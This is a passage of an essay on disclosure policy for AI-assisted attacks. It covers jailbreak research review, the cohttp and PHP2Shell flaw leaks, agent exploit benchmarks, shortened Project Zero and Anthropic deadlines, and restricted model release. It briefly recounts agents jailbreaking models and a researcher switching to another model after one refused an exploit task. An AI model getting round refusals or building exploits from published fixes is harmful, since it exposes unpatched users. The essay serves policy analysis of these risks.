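If the agent works better than expected and gets a model to give real help with a pathogen, the AI team may carry on, whereas a virologist with a comparably surprising result has to stop and report it within 24 hours. The team can report the jailbreak to the company, and might earn a reward if the company has invited the team to a suitable programme, but it has no general duty to tell anyone.

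The companies whose models the team is testing can impose the nearest thing to a sanction by suspending its accounts mid-project, much faster than any agency could withdraw a grant. But a company has a stake in what the team finds, and suspension can't stop a team that uses an open-weight model. If a conference rejects the paper, the team can still post it online the same day.

By July 2027, NIH-funded laboratories will also have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a federal screening policy, according to the Harvard Medical School list. An AI company that checks who is using its model is in a similar position to a DNA supplier, except that people can avoid such checks by downloading some models, while DNA has to be physically supplied.

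The whole procedure could be copied for AI, but two parts would work badly, the first being the definition. A rule about dangerous outcomes picks out a small part of virology because most virologists don't set out to make something dangerous. The same rule would cover every jailbreak researcher, since they all try to make models misbehave. A useful trigger would have to depend on how severe the harm could be, perhaps by covering only attacks that help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

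The other is timing. A 90-day review is tolerable for an experiment that takes years and needs a special laboratory. The whole experiment in *ADVERSA* took 65 minutes. Someone who can do the work in an afternoon, without a grant, has little to lose by skipping a three-month review. Review before funding therefore makes the most sense for large projects, such as training a model to attack computer networks, where researchers need money and an institution's support.

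### Proposals to extend review to AI

Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis argued in 2024 that the criteria for dual-use research of concern could be redefined for large language models. Happe and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents that break into computer systems. They suggest that the most dangerous capabilities may need oversight comparable to biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with different pathogens. Under their proposal, ethics boards with a specific mandate would judge how a new model might spread and help attackers before anyone published it. If a model could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, researchers would test it only in isolation and not release it openly.

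This would put the main review just before publication, closer to what the NSABB did in 2011 than to the funding decisions of 2026. By then the model already exists, and its makers have spent the money and want the credit. A board that reviewed the proposal before funding could ask for a weaker model or a safer test. It could not foresee everything the model would be able to do, so such a project probably needs review both before funding and before publication.

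In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, added "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use goods. Happe and colleagues recount how researchers and companies protested that such a broad control would obstruct ordinary work, such as reporting flaws across borders and running international bug bounties. The United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the parties later narrowed it. A review system for AI attacks could cause the same problems if it treated every working jailbreak as a weapon.

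A narrow review system could also miss dangerous research, especially if it looked for scientific novelty. Happe and colleagues point out that even a minor improvement becomes alarming if it makes attacks much cheaper. Jailbreak Foundry, for example, introduced no new jailbreak, so a board that asked only whether the team had discovered a dangerous attack could have approved it without discussion. The board would have done better to ask how much skilled work it saved an attacker.

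## The cohttp flaw: how little information an agent needs

cohttp is a library, written in the programming language OCaml, for building web servers and the programs that connect to them (OCaml, *cohttp*, 2023). In August 2026, developers shared a fix for a security flaw in cohttp so that others could discuss it before release. About ten minutes later, a website run by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor and core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, began receiving requests that tested for that kind of flaw.

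OCaml's security page asks people to report serious flaws privately, and the project's response team can keep a report under embargo. But open-source developers usually discuss changes to their code in public, and a fix shows where the flaw was. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that such a discussion normally takes a few days and that a release within a week or two is reasonable. On that schedule, attackers who read the discussion could have a week or more before users could install the fix.

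### What Madhavapeddy saw and what he inferred

Madhavapeddy inferred from the timing and type of request that automated programs were watching public code repositories for security fixes. This is plausible because the probes matched the flaw, but scanners constantly try common attacks on public web servers, and ten minutes on one server can't rule out coincidence. It would help to know how many such probes the site normally receives.

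Even if someone was watching the repository, they may not have used an AI agent, because a simple script that noticed a security fix and sent a standard set of requests could have been just as fast. Madhavapeddy also reported only probes, not a break-in.

His own test is better evidence about agents. He knew only roughly what the flaw was about, but his agents found a way to exploit it. He used DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused the task. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that he could have been exploiting the flaw well before the public patch.

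The test covered one flaw, and the tester was an expert who could easily tell whether an agent had found the right thing. There is also no comparison with agents that had no hint. If such agents would have found the flaw anyway, the hint mattered less than Madhavapeddy suggests, but secrecy would protect users even less, since an attacker wouldn't need to hear about the flaw.

### Why a hint can be enough

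The agents in Jailbreak Foundry had the full text of each paper. Madhavapeddy's agents had much less, but they could read cohttp's source code, which contained the flaw. An attacker who has the code of thousands of libraries mainly lacks a reason to search cohttp for this kind of mistake. A rumour gives them that reason, and an agent can then read the code and test its guesses by running the program.

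Removing details from a publication therefore protects people only if readers can't recover those details another way. For a flaw in open-source software, they can read the code, and for a text jailbreak, they can test guesses on the target model. The details are harder to recover for a product that runs only on a company's servers, because an agent can send it requests but can't read its code.

An author who knows the results on withholding code might decide to cut the method from the paper as well. But the cohttp case suggests that for some attacks an agent could need only the abstract, which usually names the target and the general idea. Fang and colleagues didn't test that, so for jailbreaks it is still only a reasonable worry.

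### A test on unpublished flaws

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of hints more systematically in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They gave AI agents five pieces of software with flaws that had no public advisory or fix. The team had investigated four of the flaws, and the fifth was in a protocol variant built for the study. Agents had up to three hours to either write an exploit or repair the flaw, and fixed test programs scored the result from 0 to 1. Some agents received only the task instructions, while others were also told where in the source code to look.

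In an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the extra location hint improved one attack, made two worse and left four unchanged. It improved one of nine repairs and left the rest unchanged. Seven pairs of attacks are too few to show that location hints don't help attackers. The basic instructions may also have contained enough information for the agents already, which would fit Madhavapeddy's experience.

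But GPT-6 Sol's attacks scored only 0.118 on average, with or without the hint, so knowing a flaw exists is often not enough to exploit it. Other models did much better on the same software, with Anthropic's Opus 5 averaging 0.600 and the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 averaging 0.593 and 0.519. An author deciding how much to reveal can't assume an attacker will use one of the weaker models.

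The study's main question was whether agents are better at attack or defence, and the answer depended on the software. Across seven combinations of model and tools, repair scored higher than attack in two of the five environments and lower in three. The widest gap was between 0.603 for attack and 0.083 for repair. Heldt and colleagues caution that the two scores have different success criteria, so a higher attack score doesn't directly measure an advantage.

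They also tested three systems on 209 memory-safety flaws that were already public, giving the agents diagnostic output from a crash. GPT-5.5 produced a working attack for 201 of them (96%) and a repair for 178 (85%). Opus 4.7 produced 167 attacks and 120 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex produced more repairs (175) than attacks (161), but that difference could be chance. Attacks look much easier on the public flaws, but this doesn't measure what disclosure adds, because these flaws may be easier and the models may have seen some of them in training.

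To limit hints in their own paper, Heldt and colleagues reported the real flaws privately, identified the software only by letters, and hid even the general type of weakness. Hiding the type would have seemed excessive when a reader needed weeks to search a large program by hand.

### The PHP flaws

The PHP project had a much larger secret to keep, a pair of flaws known as PHP2Shell that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers of about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known.

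The security firm Wiz says it found the first flaw on 19 August 2026 with its own tool and two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), Wiz confirmed within two days that the flaw worked against the website systems Drupal and WordPress. It reported its findings to the PHP security team on 24 August. PHP acknowledged the reports on 21 September and began work on a fix.

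The PHP Foundation gives a different account of the discovery. According to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, the foundation credits another firm, Calif, which was using an OpenAI programme for open-source projects, and says that Wiz and others verified the flaws later. The two accounts would be compatible if both firms found the flaws independently. Such a rediscovery would be a warning that someone with worse intentions could find them too, but the published accounts don't establish whether it happened.

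PHP planned to release the fix on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. On 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. The PHP Foundation says no technical details leaked, but Poireault reports that the original forum post named the affected versions and said an attacker could take over a server. PHP published an early warning that evening and moved the release a day earlier.

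At about 20:00 UTC, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The firm deleted it, but copies spread, and the PHP Foundation says that the few extra details helped people develop exploits faster. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw exploitation attempts before the patches came out on 21 October.

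Events therefore overtook the planned date, and the leak was probably not the only cause. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, gives the date as 17 October, three days before the reference numbers appeared. Whoever made the attempt may have found the flaws independently or heard about them from an organisation that knew, and could even have been a researcher. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, notes that when the security firm WatchTowr reported attacks on 21 October, it didn't identify the attackers or say how many organisations they had compromised.

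The case is consistent with Madhavapeddy's argument but doesn't prove it, because the video gave attackers more than a rumour. It also shows how hard it has become to warn people safely. The British and EU cybersecurity agencies told organisations to get ready to patch, and many sites went offline as a precaution. Those warnings helped administrators, but attackers also learned from them that PHP was worth searching. After the leak, the PHP project was probably right to issue its own warning, since silence would have left only the defenders uninformed.

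The release came 58 days after Wiz's report, within the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows, so a 90-day deadline would not have prevented the problem. In hindsight, the four weeks before PHP acknowledged the report look like a more serious delay than they would have when only Wiz was likely to know about the flaw.

### The fix as a hint

Once a fix is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. This has long been possible, but it used to take skill. After reporting a different flaw in web servers, Calif wrote that any capable AI model could turn the public fixes into a working exploit.

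A flaw in WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, shows how little time site owners can have to install a fix. The researcher who found it needed just over ten hours of model time, which cost about $25, according to the security company Securonix. WordPress released the fix on Friday 17 July 2026, and two other teams reproduced the whole attack over the weekend. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that attackers began testing sites within hours of the release.

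The patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users, used to be survivable because attackers also needed time. The average time they take to exploit a flaw, as tracked by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, fell from 63 days to below zero in seven years, according to the security company Zafran. A negative figure means that, on average, exploitation starts before there is a patch. A reader commenting on Schneier's post gives the latest figure as minus seven days.

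The average is weaker evidence about agents than it seems. Much of the fall came before agents could write exploits, so AI can't be the whole explanation. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average down a long way. The average also covers only exploited flaws, so it doesn't measure how likely a newly published flaw is to be attacked.

### How many flaws attackers use

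*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) counts the flaws disclosed each month and those that attackers were known to have used. Google's analysts separated zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, from n-days, which are already public. They also tried to identify which flaws AI had found, though they say public data undercounts these. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the main figures. The n-day figures below are the total minus zero-days.

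| Monthly count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| Flaws exploited | 10.5 (2025 average) | 18 (2026 average to August) |
| Zero-days exploited | 8 (2025 average) | 11 (2026 average to August) |
| N-days exploited | about 2.5 (2025 average) | about 7 (2026 average to August) |

The number of n-days exploited each month nearly tripled, while zero-days rose by about a third. That would be expected if agents had made it easier to build exploits from published information. Google suggests this only as a possibility, because its counts don't show what tools the attackers used. Zero-days also jumped to 22 in August, so the pattern may be changing.

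Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* gives more direct evidence from one case. It describes the first attacker Google had caught using a zero-day exploit that the company believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that.

Still, attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws researchers find. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in September that more than 67,000 new flaws had already entered the public record in 2026. On those figures, attackers used about two in every thousand.

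That estimate is rough because the two counts cover slightly different periods, attackers may exploit some flaws without anyone noticing, and they have had little time to exploit the newest ones. Even if the true number of exploited flaws were ten times higher, it would be only about 2% of the total.

Attackers leave most flaws alone, even though an agent can build an exploit cheaply, mostly because they need more than an exploit. They also need a victim worth attacking who runs the flawed software and hasn't updated it, and someone to make use of the access afterwards. Google found that attackers still concentrate on systems exposed to the internet, such as the security devices at the edge of company networks. It tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software in 2026 but could confirm the exploitation of only a handful.

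The low overall share is therefore reassuring for someone publishing a flaw in an obscure program, but not for someone who has found one in PHP. After an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week. Half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google thinks much of the difference in risk arises because researchers point agents at critical systems. If so, the flaws that agents find are more likely than most to be among the few that attackers want.

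The share could also rise if exploits become so easy to write that smaller targets are worth attacking. The probes of Madhavapeddy's site might be an early sign, since few criminals would previously have spent days on an OCaml library. But one set of probes is weak evidence, and Google's count of exploited flaws is still small.

### Shorter embargoes and faster fixes

According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy wants open-source projects to develop security fixes in private and release updates continuously, so that they reveal less before a fix is ready and deliver it sooner. He also suggests "virtual patching", in which a company that handles a website's traffic blocks the attack before the site's owner has updated anything.

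Developing the cohttp fix in private would have kept anyone watching from learning of it ten minutes early. But fewer people would have checked the fix, and secrecy doesn't help once the new version is public. Virtual patching does help then, but some users get it later than others. Wordfence protected its paying customers from the WordPress flaw on the day it was disclosed, while users of its free version had to wait 30 days.

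Many maintainers don't have time to move faster. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at, so he couldn't ignore them. GitHub used to take two or three days to assign a reference number to a flaw. It now takes three or four weeks, so he has to release fixes without one. Anyone who relies on those numbers to decide what to install will hear about the fix late.

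Agents can write fixes as well as exploits, but the fixes need careful checking. When Heldt and colleagues tested agents on unpublished flaws, the agents claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with a known score, but 9 of those repairs were incomplete. In tests that included unfinished work, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 cases after the defender had stopped the original one. If a project rushes out such a fix, it shows attackers where to look while its users are still exposed.

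## Google Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

Google's Project Zero looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, and for most of its history it gave vendors 90 days to release a fix before it published the details. On 13 November 2026 the team announced that it would cut the deadline to 60 days and then to 30. Three days later Anthropic announced a similar cut for flaws its models find. Both cited faster attackers, although that might seem a reason to keep flaws secret for longer.

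### How the deadline developed

A deadline is a compromise in the old dispute over full disclosure. It gives the vendor time to write a fix but doesn't let the vendor put off publication forever. CERT/CC adopted one in 2000, and by default it publishes 45 days after a report, whether or not the vendor is ready. Google's Project Zero, set up in 2014, gave vendors 90 days.

In 2021 Project Zero adopted a "90+30" policy to give users time to install fixes. If a vendor released a fix within 90 days, the team published the vulnerability's details 30 days after the release, so a flaw fixed on day 83 became public on day 113. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published on day 90, though a vendor that was nearly finished could ask for two more weeks.

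The extra month was meant to cover the patch gap. In 2025 Tim Willis of Project Zero described a delay that comes before this gap, which he called the "upstream patch gap". For example, a company that makes phone chips may have fixed its driver, but phone owners have nothing to install until the phone makers include the fix in their own updates.

Project Zero began a trial on 29 July 2025 to warn companies further down the supply chain. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it named the vendor and the product and gave the dates of the report and the deadline. As before, it withheld the technical details until later.

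The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* that he liked the extra pressure the trial put on vendors but thought notices with no indication of severity could cause panic. He also pointed out that Google gains when its competitors' products look insecure. One of his readers replied that half of the flaws then listed were in Google's own products.

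Willis expected the notices not to help attackers, because they contained nothing that would make the flaw materially easier to find. That judgement was fair in 2025 but looks less safe after the cohttp case, although the name of a large product is a much weaker hint than the one Madhavapeddy's agents had.

### The policy of 13 November 2026

Under its new policy, called "Full X", Project Zero reports a flaw to the vendor, waits X days and publishes the details, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets X at 90 for now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The policy removes the 30 days for installing a fix and the two-week grace period.

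The 90-day deadline has a few exceptions. A separate Google policy covers flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has made the details public, and it will if the vendor asks. It will also still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

Silvanovich gives three reasons for the change. The first is rediscovery. Language models help attackers find flaws, so someone else, perhaps with bad intentions, is more likely to find a flaw while the vendor is still working on it. She writes that a flaw reported today poses a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported a year ago did.

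Her second reason is that attackers can quickly work backwards from a fix to an exploit. She considers zero time between the two "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". If that is right, withholding the details for a month after the fix hides them from very few attackers, and it may leave users thinking they have a month to install the fix safely.

The last reason is workload. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old policy, the team had to agree with the vendor on whether each flaw was fixed, which often took several rounds of messages, especially for code that runs only on the vendor's servers. A fixed date removes that negotiation and lets both sides automate the process. The team will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the date.

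Before settling on the policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often. They worried mainly that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving how they produce fixes. They also thought a very short deadline would push Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from people who set no deadline. And some vendors might stop trying if they couldn't possibly meet the deadline.

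The gradual schedule addresses the first and last of these worries reasonably well, since a vendor has more than a year to prepare for the 30-day deadline. It does much less about the second, because a vendor with two reports in 2028 will still have a reason to start with the one that has a publication date.

### Anthropic's shorter windows

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws that the company reports to vendors and open-source maintainers from 1 January 2027. It cuts the disclosure window, the time between the private report and publication, from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

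If the fix comes in time, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days, down from 45, before it publishes full technical details. In effect, Anthropic has adopted the kind of policy that Project Zero has just given up, but with a much shorter deadline for the fix.

The table shows when details of a serious flaw would become public under each policy, depending on when the vendor releases a fix. It leaves out extensions and exceptions.

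| Policy | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 47 | Fix on day 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to 2026 (90+30) | Day 50 | Day 77 | Day 113 |
| Project Zero now (Full 90) | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero from February 2027 (Full 60) | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60, before the fix |
| Project Zero from January 2028 (Full 30) | Day 30 | Day 30, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| Anthropic from January 2027 | Day 50 | Day 30, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

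Oddly, Full 90 keeps some details secret for longer than the old policy did. A vendor that fixes a flaw on day 20 now gets 70 days between the fix and publication, up from 30. Only vendors that take more than 60 days to fix a flaw get less time than before. Project Zero will publish earlier across the board only when X falls, and even at the 60-day stage, a vendor that fixes a flaw on day 20 will get 40 days, 10 more than under the old policy.

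Anthropic also allows far more room for judgement. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days. The company will agree on a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that need a change to a technical standard. The new windows don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

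If a deadline is flexible, people may stop believing in it. In November 2026 Anthropic had still not published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, even though 90 days was its own limit. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Project Zero's fixed date avoids this problem, but it sometimes means publishing a flaw a day before its fix.

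### Should severity change the deadline?

Project Zero sets the same deadline for every flaw. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may leave a minor flaw unfixed for a while, but others can discover it just as easily. She adds that the team reports only flaws of substantial severity, so it has less need for separate severity classes than someone who reports everything.

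Anthropic doesn't explain why serious flaws get the shorter window. The obvious argument is that each day with a serious flaw is worse for users than a day with a minor one, so maintainers should fix the serious one first.

Severity alone doesn't settle how long the deadline should be, because a critical flaw does more harm if attackers find it during a long embargo, but also if Anthropic publishes it on day 30 and the fix arrives on day 47. The better argument for two windows is that they give a maintainer with twenty reports and a free weekend a rough order in which to work.

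Silvanovich's claim about discovery is also a little too strong. Attackers look for flaws that let them take over a machine, and they use their tools on the software where such flaws are most valuable. A serious flaw in a web server is therefore probably more likely to be rediscovered than a minor one in the same program, which would favour a shorter deadline for the serious flaw.

The two classes may cause arguments. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating unless there is credible evidence of active attacks or a similar reason not to. A maintainer who rates a flaw "medium" therefore gains 15 days. Most maintainers probably won't abuse this, but it allows the kind of negotiation that Project Zero wanted to eliminate.

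### Does it help to wait after a fix?

Anthropic waits so that users can install the fix before a detailed account of the flaw is public. Users need that time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in software security and of a decade of public flaw records, cites a study in which automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, while updates that people had to install themselves took 41 days. In large companies, a fix for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

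When a 30-day wait before publishing the details ends, perhaps half of users are protected. The wait helps the others only to the extent that attackers need those details. If an agent can work out the flaw from the fix within hours, users who haven't updated are exposed from the day of the fix, and publishing the details adds little to their risk.

The public records partly support Project Zero here, though not for the reason Silvanovich gives. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their public record. The median time from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Attackers therefore exploited the flaws they wanted most long before a 30-day wait would have ended, even when agents couldn't yet write exploits, so waiting has offered weak protection for these flaws for years.

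The wait probably does some good for the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use. It keeps a finished explanation from people who wouldn't bother to work one out, and it does defenders little harm as long as they can install the fix. The case for waiting is weaker if defenders need the details, for instance to recognise an attack in their logs, and Anthropic's policy allows earlier publication in that case. The wait is more useful when a program's source code is secret, because it is harder to compare the versions before and after the fix.

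### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Setting a deadline partly means guessing how soon someone else will find the same flaw. The vendor can take its time if that is likely to take years, but if someone will find the flaw next month, each extra week of secrecy protects users less than it seems to.

The best-known older estimate of how often different people find the same flaw comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and colleagues at the research institute RAND. They examined 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and made public 5.7% of the underlying flaws.

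A simple formula turns a yearly figure into one for any disclosure window. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, the probability that someone else finds the flaw within t days is

1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ is the daily rate. A yearly probability of 5.7% gives a λ of about 0.00016. Over 90 days, λt is then 0.0145, and the probability is 1.4%.

Suppose AI has made rediscovery twenty times as frequent, a figure assumed here to show how the result changes. Multiplying 5.7% by twenty would give an impossible 114% a year, so twenty has to multiply λ instead.

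| Days of secrecy | Chance of rediscovery at RAND's rate | Chance at twenty times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 45 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 60 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 90 | 1.4% | 25% |

Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents about one rediscovery per hundred flaws at the old rate, hardly enough to justify the trouble, but about sixteen at the higher rate.

RAND's figure is probably too low as a measure of how many people know about a flaw. The team could count only flaws that had become public, so it missed any that, say, a criminal group and an intelligence agency had both found and kept secret. Ablon also warned that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws. RAND's own figure for 90 days was 0.87%, lower than the formula's 1.4%, but the two can differ because RAND took the median of many separate 90-day periods.

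Harvard's Belfer Center published a much higher estimate, also in 2017, that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the share was 20% within 90 days, which corresponds to a λ about 15 times RAND's. An assumed factor of twenty is therefore less extreme than it sounds, since Android's rate was already close to that before AI could find flaws.

The Android figures also show that the formula is wrong to assume a constant rate. A constant rate that gives 20% at 90 days would give 26% at 120 days, but the Belfer team found only a little over 21%. Rediscoveries seem to cluster soon after the first discovery, perhaps because several people study the same new feature or use the same new tool. If so, many duplicates will turn up even within 30 days, and the shorter deadline will prevent fewer of them than the table suggests.

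#### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated RAND's study since agents became good at finding flaws. Anthropic writes that it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no number. The closest thing to a current rate comes from maintainers on oss-security, a public mailing list. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during the embargo. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of valid security bugs more than once.

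Bagnall doesn't say how far apart the duplicate reports were. If they all came within 90 days of the first, the figure of a third would mean a rate about 28 times RAND's. If they were spread over a year, the rate would be about seven times RAND's. Either way, the figure is one developer's rough impression of one project, but it is consistent with Anthropic's remark.

Lbath and colleagues add that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. This makes it more likely that Wiz and Calif found it independently, which their own accounts left open. More people are also looking for flaws. Public flaw records credited 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credits.

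Experiments can measure a narrower question, how often a model finds a particular flaw once somebody has pointed it at the right code. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that the security firm AISLE had already found with AI. The models were given the files that contained each flaw, with no description of it. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four tries, and all the runs together found 85. Three inexpensive models, with twelve passes between them, found 70 for $66.

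The authors work for AISLE, which has an interest in showing that its kind of tool works without the most expensive models. The sample also consists entirely of flaws that AI had already found. It is still the right sample for judging Anthropic's deadline, because Anthropic's reports are also about flaws found by AI.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and settings, each of which searched the same code twice. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws, of which only 38 (14%) were found by just one model. An attacker using a different model from the defender's would have had a good chance of finding most of the other 227, but might have needed several attempts, because the same model often found different flaws on its second run.

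An experiment with harder flaws had very different results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) chose six flaws in operating systems and video software, all linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They gave each of three other models the right files and three attempts at each flaw, and only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded. The models usually settled on some other plausible mistake in the same file.

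The two results conflict less than they seem to, because rediscovery is probably now common for flaws in web software and still much rarer for subtle flaws in systems code. In *HoF-Bench*, nine of the eleven flaws that every model missed when given background notes on the code were in C, the language of most operating systems, while nearly all of the easiest ones were in web applications. A single deadline for both kinds of flaw will be too long for those in web software or too short for the subtle ones in systems code.

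None of these experiments gives a value for λ, which depends on how often people look for the flaw as well as how often they succeed. They also don't show who is looking. A second researcher who reports the flaw privately does no harm, but nobody knows what share of rediscoveries are made by attackers.

### Why publish sooner if attackers are faster?

When attackers work faster, keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time, because someone else will probably find it sooner. But publishing the flaw before it is fixed also does more damage, because attackers can use the details the same day. Project Zero and Anthropic favored earlier publication because they expect a shorter deadline to produce earlier fixes. This reasoning doesn't apply to a jailbreak that no company knows how to fix.

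If vendors given 90 days take all of them, the higher rate in the worked example means a 25% chance that somebody else learns of a flaw before it is fixed. Under a 30-day deadline, the chance is 9% if the vendor finishes in time and 100% if it doesn't. By this rough estimate, the shorter deadline lowers the overall chance only if vendors fix more than about 82% of flaws within 30 days. At RAND's old rate, they would have to fix 99%.

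Even 82% is too low, because the calculation counts every rediscovery as being as bad as publication. On the other hand, it leaves out vendors that fix a flaw in 40 days when they would once have taken 90. Their users are exposed for ten days after publication but safe for the next fifty.

Vendors are a long way from that today. Lbath and colleagues analysed 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix them. Every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days, so at least half of the fixes each year missed even the old 90-day deadline.

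Fixes may take more than three months. Vendors may instead be working to the deadline they have, which would explain why the median stays just under 120 days. The record of Google's Chrome browser suggests that vendors could work faster. In 2026 its developers fixed outsiders' reports in a median of 36 to 45 days, and those that named an AI system as the finder in a median of 16 to 26 days. But Chrome has a large paid security team, and the Zero Day Initiative's median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, although that figure is based on only 28 cases.

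The PHP flaws show how a 30-day deadline can affect a project with fewer people. Counting from Wiz's report, the details would have become public on 23 September 2026, two days after the PHP team acknowledged the report. The team might well have answered sooner if it had faced a deadline, and under Anthropic's policy an outside coordinator would have been asking for an answer from 8 September. If the team still hadn't answered sooner, attackers would have had the details about four weeks before a fix.

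Maintainers had been saying for months that they couldn't keep up. In April, Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, said his team's processes were "bursting at the seams" even with a 90-day limit. Another contributor to the same discussion asked researchers who go public to at least supply a possible fix rather than just leave the work to a stranger. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629.

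Anthropic admits that shorter windows may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to send a suggested fix where it can, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. Both measures should help, but volunteers still have limited time, and somebody has to check that the suggested fix works.

Yet some maintainers want less secrecy than either company proposes. One participant in the mailing-list discussion argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, and Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask for this. An embargo adds work because the few people allowed to know about the flaw can't ask anyone else for help. If an attacker is likely to find the flaw anyway, maintainers may do better to fix it publicly right away.

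Bagnall counters that because agents can build an exploit from a fix, it is now more important for everyone who ships the software to release the fix at the same time, which takes private coordination. He also doubts that all projects need the same process. Workstations at his company update small programs such as the download tool curl without anyone noticing, while some of his colleagues seem to spend their whole week planning OpenStack upgrades.

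## Claude Mythos: restricting the agent instead of the paper

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. Unlike a publication norm, this kind of control applies to the agent, so papers can stay public. If an agent does the skilled work of turning a paper into an exploit, the company that runs the agent can refuse the work.

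If a company stops its agent from building exploits, the restriction covers every paper already published, whereas an author who withholds code protects people from only one attack. Unlike an author, who can't take a paper back, the company can also change the rule at any time. But the restriction works only while attackers have no other agent that is about as good.

### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early attempt to restrict a model for safety reasons. The company published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, and it looked for misuse between releases. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The two students at Brown had released their copy by then.

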